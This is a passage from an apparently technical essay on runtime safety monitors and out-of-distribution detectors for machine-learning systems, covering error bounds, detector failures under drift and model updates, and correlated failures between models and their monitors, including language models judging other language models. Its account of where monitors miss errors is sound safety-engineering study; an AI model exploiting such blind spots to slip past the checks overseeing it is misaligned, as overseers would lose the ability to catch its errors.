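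The developer fixes the monitor's threshold, runs the system on fresh labelled inputs and counts the model's errors among the inputs the monitor accepts. Suppose the monitor accepts 900 of 1,000 inputs and the model gets 9 of these wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, and the standard upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 1.7%. A developer who tries ten thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one must allow for ten chances of a lucky result, for instance by computing each limit at 99.5% confidence.

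This limit too assumes that future inputs are exchangeable with the test inputs. Suppose all the test inputs were daytime scenes, but one input in ten is later a night scene. The monitor accepts 90% of day scenes and 60% of night scenes, and the model errs on 1% of the accepted day scenes and 30% of the accepted night scenes. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Accepted day scenes make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of all inputs and contribute 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081 in errors.
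- Accepted night scenes make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of all inputs and contribute 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 in errors.
- The error rate among accepted inputs is (0.0081 + 0.018) / (0.81 + 0.06) = 3.0%, well over the limit of 1.7%.

The guarantee can fail even if the pictures do not change. A round sign with the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour in Britain. A sign reader trained in Germany would misread the limit in Britain, and a detector that examines only the picture of the sign would have no basis for rejecting it.

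### What clean test results add

Developers can test the detector on kinds of unfamiliar input that they can name and collect. If its true miss rate on such inputs is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. If the detector misses one input, the developer needs about 470 trials to support 1%. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one night drive show the same street and headlights, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

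The limit applies only to the mixture that the testers sampled. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs on which it fails. Those probabilities come from the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use, so a model's failure rate depends on the profile, as does a detector's miss rate. If 240 of the 300 clean trials took place at night and 60 in rain, they support a miss-rate limit of 1% for that mixture, but only 5% for rain alone and none for snow. If night and rain in those proportions account for 80% of departures from the envelope, the only limit that holds for all departures is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

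### The worst case over many inputs

A low average miss rate may also be the wrong target. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) argues that averages hide rare events with severe consequences, one of which can be enough to destroy trust in a model. Vasiliuk instead proposes assessing the expected maximum risk over a limited number of inputs, which depends on both how many inputs the system processes and how often unfamiliar ones occur.

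In the worked example for the hazard sum, accepted errors outside the envelope occur at a rate of 0.00015 per input, so the chance of at least one is about 1.5% over 100 inputs and 78% over 10,000. Suppose an error inside the envelope causes 1 unit of harm and an error outside it causes 100. The average harm from accepted errors is then about 0.015 per input, however long the system runs. But the expected harm from the worst single error rises from about 1.5 over 100 inputs to about 78 over 10,000. A safety case for a whole fleet should therefore state how many inputs the fleet will process.

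By the same reasoning, some systems hardly need a detector. If a system processes so few inputs that it will probably never encounter an unfamiliar one, improving its performance on familiar inputs helps more than adding a detector. Vasiliuk found that errors on familiar inputs often account for most of the total risk in popular vision benchmarks, as they did for the CIFAR10 network when new classes were rare.

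### How to justify the assumptions

Collecting more data under familiar conditions does not remove the need for an assumption about unfamiliar ones. *Learning to Test* (2026), which concerns instability in dynamic systems, gives a general reason. Two systems can behave identically within the recorded range and differently everywhere else. The recorded data are the same for both, so any test of those data gives the same result. If enough future inputs fall outside the recorded range, the developer needs an assumption about how behavior inside that range relates to behavior outside it.

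Exchangeability is the easiest assumption to support. Developers can draw calibration inputs at random from actual use, replace them regularly and recompute the bounds whenever the camera, the software or the area of operation changes. If the mix of conditions changes in a known way, weather records or traffic counts can supply the weights. Engineers can defend a box-shaped envelope if each limit comes from physics or the design of the equipment, and if they have tested the corners, where several variables are extreme at once.

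A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is much harder to defend. Developers can measure the distance for the kinds of unfamiliar input they have collected, but the next kind may lie closer. The network that confused dogs with cats is direct evidence that its features need not keep that distance.

Another approach is to put an upper limit on how often unnamed kinds of input occur and assume the detector catches none of them. Suppose reviewers examine 30,000 inputs drawn at random from the fleet's records, including those the monitor accepted, and find that every one is either inside the envelope or of a kind the developers have named and tested. By the rule of 3/n, at most about 1 input in 10,000 is of an unnamed kind, at 95% confidence. If the monitor accepts all of these and the model gets them all wrong, they add 0.0001 to the hazard, which raises the total in the worked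 example from 0.00028 to about 0.00038, still below the target of 0.0005. The argument holds only if the reviewers can recognise an unnamed kind of input and the fleet keeps operating as it did when they drew the sample. If the cars enter a new country, the reviewers have to examine a new sample.

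## How detectors fail when conditions change

An out-of-distribution detector also learns from data, so it too is reliable only within a limited range of conditions. Its measured miss rate and false alarm rate hold for the kinds of input, the image processing and the model version that the developers tested. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain (ODD) in a safety argument.

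### Unfamiliar pictures with higher likelihoods

Density methods assume that a model of the training data will give unfamiliar pictures a low likelihood, p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that several kinds of generative model can give unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than familiar ones. They trained one called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures higher likelihoods.

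Newer models have the same fault. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern flow model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihoods to distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.105, meaning that the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 picture in about nine out of ten pairings.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the failure of likelihood-based detection to background statistics, which many kinds of data share. Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA from known classes of bacteria, and its likelihood distinguished unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be the same in known and unknown bacteria. They therefore trained a second model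 on copies of the data with randomly changed letters. The changes destroy the specific patterns but leave most of the background, so dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should cancel the background.

Suppose a known sequence has a log-likelihood of −1,050, with −1,000 from the background and −50 from the specific patterns. An unknown sequence has −900 from the background and −90 from the patterns, so its total is −990, which is higher even though the known sequence should score higher. If a second model gives the same background values but −100 for each sequence's patterns, the log ratio (the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's) is 50 for the known sequence and 10 for the unknown one, which puts them in the right order.

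Another explanation starts from the geometry of high-dimensional data. In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre. But almost all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away from it, because there is so much more space at that distance. A picture at the centre would have an enormous likelihood and almost never occur. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low:

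reject x if |−log p(x) − H| > ε

Here H is the average of −log p over the training data, and ε is the threshold. The test cannot detect unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods are ordinary.

The model's estimate of p(x) may also be wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that we should expect high likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs if the model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, if familiar inputs cluster tightly around −1 and 1 and the model is a single bell curve, the best fit peaks at 0, where there are no data.

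These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) matched leading detectors by computing likelihoods from the features of pretrained networks instead of pixels, which suggests that pixel statistics cause much of the problem. Fitting the training data more closely does not reliably help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, detection improved steadily as the researchers deliberately worsened a density model's fit to ImageNet features. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained generative models mostly detect better than fully trained ones, although Nalisnick and colleagues saw the reversal at every stage of Glow's training. Estimation error could still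 be responsible, because developers measure fit on familiar data, and a model can fit that data well but be badly wrong elsewhere.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang (2022) argues that the likelihood ratio is the principled score, not merely a repair, and that successful methods differ mainly in how they construct the second dataset. A developer who uses a ratio still has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Ren and colleagues, for instance, used other unfamiliar data, real or simulated, to choose how many letters to change.

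### Rankings that change with the test

Bomatter and colleagues compared several corrections on three collections of pictures. The complexity correction adjusts for the size of a picture's compressed file, because simple pictures tend to get high likelihoods. Their own method, SITN, runs the flow model backwards to turn each picture into 3,072 numbers. For a familiar picture, these numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so SITN checks their distribution and whether they are correlated. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

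| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
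| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction does worse than plain likelihood when the training data are faces, although a developer who saw only the first row would adopt it with some confidence. SITN does best in five of the six comparisons, but it can flag familiar pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the flow model does not turn those into proper noise. It also does worse than typicality on pictures with reduced contrast (0.60 against 0.69), but better on pictures with artificial fog (0.64 against 0.48).

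Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) found the same instability in monitors for classifiers. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, they ran three monitors on 79 test collections, and none was better than the others by a statistically significant margin. They scored each monitor from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). ALOOC, which tries to reconstruct each picture, scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy artificial snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On CIFAR-10 it did better in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). The classifier was a small, old design, so these scores may not carry over to current networks. Adding a monitor also made results worse in familiar conditions, lowering the score on ordinary traffic signs from 0.96 for the classifier alone to between 0.50 and 0.64.

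Combining detectors doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* added a distance score to a confidence score, which helped some networks recognise pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar plants and animals.

### Similar content and altered appearance

Detectors generally have more trouble with near OOD inputs than with far ones, as with the dogs that a network could barely tell from cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found the same difficulty in text. BART, a language model, was trained on one collection of sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, and was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI, another collection for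 the same task. They accepted more than 92% of pairs from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

A detector that misses the SNLI pairs may do little harm, since a model trained on the same task could get many of them right. The QNLI result is more worrying because the task has changed. A safety case should therefore report the detector's results on near and far inputs separately, along with the model's error rate on each.

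A detector can be much more sensitive to changes in an image's appearance than to changes in its content. SITN, trained on CIFAR-10, detected JPEG-compressed versions of familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.97 and pixelated versions with 0.95. Its AUROC for human faces was only 0.67, although none of CIFAR-10's ten classes is a person. Heavy compression can make a classifier err, so some of the alarms it triggers may be useful. But an engineer who wants to detect new kinds of object would get many alarms caused by compression.

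Some benchmark scores measure only differences in image processing. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector that separated CIFAR-10 pictures from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the testers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to match the faces. When they shrank the faces instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, which is chance. Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the detector had separated the two collections by that blur alone. A car maker could make the same mistake if it tested a detector on familiar pictures from its own cameras and unfamiliar ones from the internet.

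Detectors that rely on a classifier's predictions can miss covariate shifts, such as changes in lighting or position. Designers want the classifier to give the same answer despite these changes, and the better it does so, the harder it is to detect the shift from its predictions.

### Pretrained networks that have already seen the test

Larger networks and more pretraining data reliably improve results on detection benchmarks. But if a network was pretrained on pictures from across the internet, its training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar test pictures, or thousands like them. Suppose developers use such a network to build a classifier of cats and dogs, then test the detector on zebras. The classifier has no label for zebras, but the underlying network has already been trained on pictures of them. The test therefore shows whether the detector can recognise a known animal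 that lacks a label, but gives little evidence about how it handles a kind of object absent from all the training data.

The effect on the miss rate can be large. Suppose 80% of the unfamiliar test pictures show things that were common in the pretraining data, and the other 20% show things that are truly new. If the detector misses 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, its miss rate on the benchmark is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. If all the unfamiliar pictures in use show truly new things, its miss rate will be 50%.

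Developers who have the pretraining data can search it for copies and close relatives of the test images. Many do not have the data, and their best evidence comes from testing on things that did not exist, or that nobody had recorded, when pretraining ended. Ren and colleagues ran a test that others could follow, in which they tuned their detectors with classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested them on classes discovered later. Without such a check, good results from pretrained encoders, such as those of Ding and colleagues, are hard to interpret as evidence of how detectors handle unforeseen inputs.

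### Drift, old thresholds and updated models

A detector can pass every test and still get worse after deployment. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications and distinguishes several causes. Data drift is a shift in the distribution of inputs away from the training data, concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and label drift is a shift in the distribution of the model's own predictions. Engineers often lack the correct answers at runtime, so they treat data drift and label drift as signs of lost accuracy. These signs can be misleading, as when fog changed the inputs but barely affected the object detectors.

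An ageing lens can push familiar pictures over an old threshold, as in the example of conformal tests. Developers can respond by resetting the threshold on recent data, but if unfamiliar pictures have become common in that data, the monitor may then accept more of them. In the invented example with ten daytime and five night pictures, the threshold of 20 rejected two of the night pictures, those at distances of 25 and 30. Suppose the developers reset the threshold every month so that the monitor rejects at most a tenth of recent inputs, and this month's inputs are those fifteen pictures. The monitor can now reject only one of them, so it accepts the picture at 25, and the miss rate rises from 60% to 80%.

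A monitor whose threshold is repeatedly reset may never report slow drift, because it rejects about the same share of inputs every month. Before each reset, somebody has to inspect a sample of recent inputs and decide which belong inside the envelope. Running the original detector and threshold alongside the current ones would also show how far conditions have moved.

Updating the model can disable a detector. Suppose a detector measures squared distance from an average of zero in the model's feature space, and retraining halves every feature while the next layer doubles its weights. The model's answers stay the same, but every squared distance falls to a quarter of its old value. The five night pictures now score between 2.25 and 7.5, so the detector accepts them all at the old threshold of 20. A detector that examines only the picture would keep its old scores, but the update may have changed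 which inputs the model gets right.

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the conditions a network can handle may not match the terms people use to define its operating domain, such as fog and rain, because those conditions depend on patterns in arrays of numbers. If an update substantially changes the conditions the network can handle, the safety measures built around the old ones need revision too. They propose probing each model to find its real domain and using the results to build better detectors, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

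Adding in-distribution training data can weaken a detector that relies on uncertainty about a model's parameters. In a test with three image classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that this uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, and detection got worse. The extra data had reduced uncertainty about how to separate the three classes, which has no bearing on whether a new image belongs to any of them.

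### Estimating performance situation by situation

One response to changing conditions is to keep measuring. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night or clear weather by day, and keep separate records for each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, with their neutral starting assumption, the estimates are:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

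uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the success rate starts at 0.5 and the uncertainty at 1. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probability. For example, if it puts the chance of rain at 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues estimated how often a network finds people in street scenes under different conditions. It found 65% of them both overall and in clear daytime scenes, and an estimated 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 people and missed 17, which gives an expected rate of 6/24, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.083. The overall figure barely reflects this weakness because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in such scenes. The 25% is itself a rough estimate, since the underlying statistics are consistent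 with anything from about 10% to 44%. People in the same picture also share its fog, so the 22 people provide less evidence than 22 independent trials would.

Weighting each situation by its frequency gives the same overall rate as the pooled estimate, 65%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few tests and from doubt about how often each situation occurs. Developers could keep the same records for a detector by counting its misses and false alarms in each situation, which would document the detector's own operating limits.

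The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant. It never discounts old evidence, so it reacts slowly when that assumption fails. In clear daytime scenes the network found 2,758 of 4,242 people, or 65%. If a fault then cut its success rate to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after another 1,000 people. Misidentifying the situation also distorts the results. When Herd and colleagues recorded clear-day evidence as foggy dawn, the estimate for foggy dawn rose noticeably. Above all, the list of situations has to be complete, because the overall figure omits any unlisted situation. Someone or something also has to judge whether each output was a success, and this study used existing labels for that.

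### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues address a different weakness, an ODD that experts have described incompletely. Their method builds the domain from recorded operating states, each a list of measurements such as altitude and speed. It places a bell-shaped bump on every recorded state, with a width that depends on how close the neighbouring states are. The affinity of a new state x combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps at that point:

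α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded states each contribute 0.5 and the others nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The state counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold with a conformal test on held-out records. If the developers also have examples of states that must stay outside the domain, the method narrows the nearest bumps until all those examples have low affinity.

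The method was tested on two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains were known. The threshold allowed it to wrongly exclude 10% of states like those on record. More than 99% of the test states it accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside that domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights had never visited large parts of the domain. A further test on the vertical system removed one region from the permitted domain. The smallest convex shape around the remaining records wrongly included 54.7% of test points from the removed region. The method's bumps included 4.2%, and 0.55% once the method had examples from that region to exclude.

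A domain of this kind shows where a system has operated, not where it is safe. The method would include a dangerous state if pilots often flew in it, and it excludes safe states that nobody recorded. The 10% limit also assumes that future states resemble the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when operation shifts away from the development data or when some records are mislabeled. Like a box-shaped envelope, their domain suits a monitor that reads a modest number of measurements better than one that examines images.

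### Failures that testing can and cannot find

Developers could find many of these faults before deployment. One test on images of house numbers exposes the likelihood reversal, in which a model assigns higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Resizing and compressing familiar and unfamiliar images in the same way shows whether a detector responds only to differences in processing. If developers rerun the full detector test after every model update, they will notice if the distances it measures have shrunk.

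Breaking the results down by situation would expose more weaknesses but require many more trials. Five kinds of weather, three of lighting and four of road make 60 situations. Limiting the miss rate to 1% in each would take 300 trials without a miss per situation, or 18,000 in total. Each further condition multiplies that number, and rare combinations such as fog at dawn are the hardest to collect.

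More testing of this kind won't reveal how a detector handles inputs that nobody has thought to collect, and the impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee. Testers also can't rule out contamination if the network's supplier keeps the pretraining data secret. Detecting drift that begins after deployment requires continued measurement. Detecting concept drift also requires knowing the correct answers, because the pictures may look the same while the correct answers change, as with the speed-limit signs in Germany and Britain.

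## When the model and its monitor fail on the same inputs

The hazard sum multiplied two rates to estimate how often the model errs and the monitor misses the error. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. Engineers met this problem decades ago in systems with two redundant parts, called channels. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail on the same demand (an occasion when the system must act). Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn that if each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, engineers cannot claim that both fail on only one in a million.

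### Easy inputs and hard inputs

Some inputs are harder than others. If one channel fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Let θA(x) be the chance that channel A fails on input x, and θB(x) the chance that channel B does. Their averages over all inputs are the ordinary failure rates, pA and pB. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, studied programs that separate teams develop by different methods. In their model, the joint failure rate is:

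P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

If the teams work separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θA(x) · θB(x). The joint failure rate is the average of this product over all inputs, which equals the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of θA and θB.

A finished program usually either always fails on a given input or never does, so θ(x) describes the development process. It is the chance that a program produced by that process would fail on x. For a neural network, the process includes the random initial weights and the sample of training data.

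Suppose A is a model and B is its monitor. B fails if it would accept an input on which A errs. One input in ten is hard, and the rest are easy.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Model fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.5% |

The monitor fails on 5.1% of all inputs but on 49% of those where the model errs. Multiplying the model's overall error rate by the monitor's overall failure rate gives a joint failure rate of 0.26%, but the true rate is almost ten times as high. The difference, about 2.2 percentage points, is the covariance between the two failures.

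An earlier model by Eckhardt and Lee covers two programs from the same development process. θA and θB are then the same, so the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than if the programs failed independently. Developing the programs by different methods can reduce the covariance or make it negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that with a negative covariance, a pair is more reliable than if its parts failed independently. If the monitor's hard inputs were a different 10% from the model's, each would still fail on 5.1% of inputs, but both would fail together on only 0.01%.

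Experiments with conventional software support this account. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) cites a NASA-funded experiment with missile-detection programs and a study of a programming contest with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second program cut the failure rate by a factor of ten to a hundred, but this average is a poor guide to any particular pair. For programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands, it would mean a joint failure every 10,000 to 100,000 demands, rather than the one in a million expected if they failed independently.

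### What a learned monitor shares with its model

Many monitors receive the same data as the model. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the model's inputs and predicts how risky its output is. If dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian, neither the model nor the monitor has the information it needs. SMIRK's detector depends on its model even more closely, since it doesn't run if the model fails to detect a person. Sharing a sensor can also defeat diversity elsewhere in a system. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from angle-of-attack readings. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

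An out-of-distribution detector needs the model's training data, because an object absent from that data should both cause the model to make errors and trigger the detector. Sharing the data is more of a problem for errors within it, although leaving out misclassified training images improved the monitor Outside-the-Box only slightly.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory, argue that several sensors may all fail to identify an object that was missing from their training data. Rain also makes sensors less accurate, but the sensors are unlikely to make the same errors, so comparing their outputs would probably reveal the problem. The paper supports both claims with engineering reasoning but no experimental evidence.

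There is more direct evidence that a monitor can fail when it relies on the model's own features. The detector that failed on dogs used the network's features, which hardly separated dogs from cats. In the runway study, strong noise made the landing model less accurate and also impaired the monitor that read its features. Probes that read a language model's activations depend on that model in the same way.

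Labelling errors are a plausible cause of shared failure, though this claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement. If annotators consistently leave wheelchair users unmarked in street scenes, a model may learn to ignore them, and a monitor trained to predict the model's errors would learn that ignoring them is correct. A test labelled by the same annotators would not count these cases as failures either.

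### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, and the two may come from the same pretrained base. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

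On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added 6.6 points there but only 2.2 on Helm, so choosing a monitor from another company may not help much. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts agreement of about 74%. Some pairs agreed far more than their origins would suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

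Suppose a model and a judge each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and the judge approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent and random, the judge would approve 0.20 × 1/3 = 6.7% of the model's wrong answers. If they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would approve 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. If the judge also erred on half of the questions the model got wrong, it would approve 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%. Kim and colleagues' agreement figures measure only the second factor in each product. When they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

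Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also reflects whether two models err on the same questions:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. For two equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, κ is the covariance of their errors divided by the largest value it could have. With more than two options, κ counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

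Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. In another test, nine models marked free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One of the nine, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Similarity still predicted the marks after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

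Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend in both studies. If a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and accurate models would do so most often. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose these more often. Goel and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so their figures may not hold for current ones. Both studies measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, and a monitor that shares a model's factual errors may still detect that model's harmful actions.

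### When the model changes and the monitor does not

The share of dangerous situations a monitor handles can change as the model improves, so a developer who measures it once may not be able to keep using that figure. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show why in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network by trial and error to drive a car in a simulated city, and saved five versions along the way. A separate monitor used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to track obstacles and brake before a collision. The monitor contained no machine learning, used a different sensor from the network, and never changed.

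They tested each version of the driving network on 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions and gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | Version 2: crashes alone | Version 2: coverage | Version 2: crashes with monitor | Version 5: crashes alone | Version 5: coverage | Version 5: crashes with monitor |
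|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the fifth version was safer than the second on its own but crashed more often than the second when each was paired with the monitor. In default traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre with the second version and failed to prevent 0.12. With the fifth, it prevented about 0.165 and failed to prevent 0.125. Training had made the network better at situations that the monitor could already handle, and the crashes that remained were mostly of kinds the monitor could not prevent.

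Applying the second version's coverage to the fifth would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic, but the actual rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess the model and monitor together after every change to the model. They offer the result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The car was still very unsafe at the end of training, and the replay method could not capture accidents caused by the monitor braking needlessly.

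Retraining can also introduce new errors while improving average accuracy. In the 2020 road-vehicle project, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified computer communications as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test items, it misclassified 784 that the old network had got right. At 99% accuracy it made about 1,700 errors, so nearly half were new. Coverage measured on the old network's errors is not direct evidence of coverage on the new ones.

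### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Sizewell B's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning it may never fail in a critical way however long it operates.

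The argument for a complex channel A and a simple channel B runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system doesn't either.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
4. The system therefore fails no more often than A fails and B is imperfect.

P(system fails) ≤ pA × P(B is imperfect)

We can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect because B's imperfection is a fixed property of the finished channel. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether B contains a fault. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand is at most 1 in 20,000.

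Both numbers are aleatory probabilities, which describe chance in the world, such as the chance that a coin lands heads. A's number is the share of demands on which it fails. B's number is the share of imperfect channels among all those that the same development process might have produced. Epistemic probability describes a person's uncertainty about the world, such as doubt about whether the coin is fair, which further evidence can reduce.

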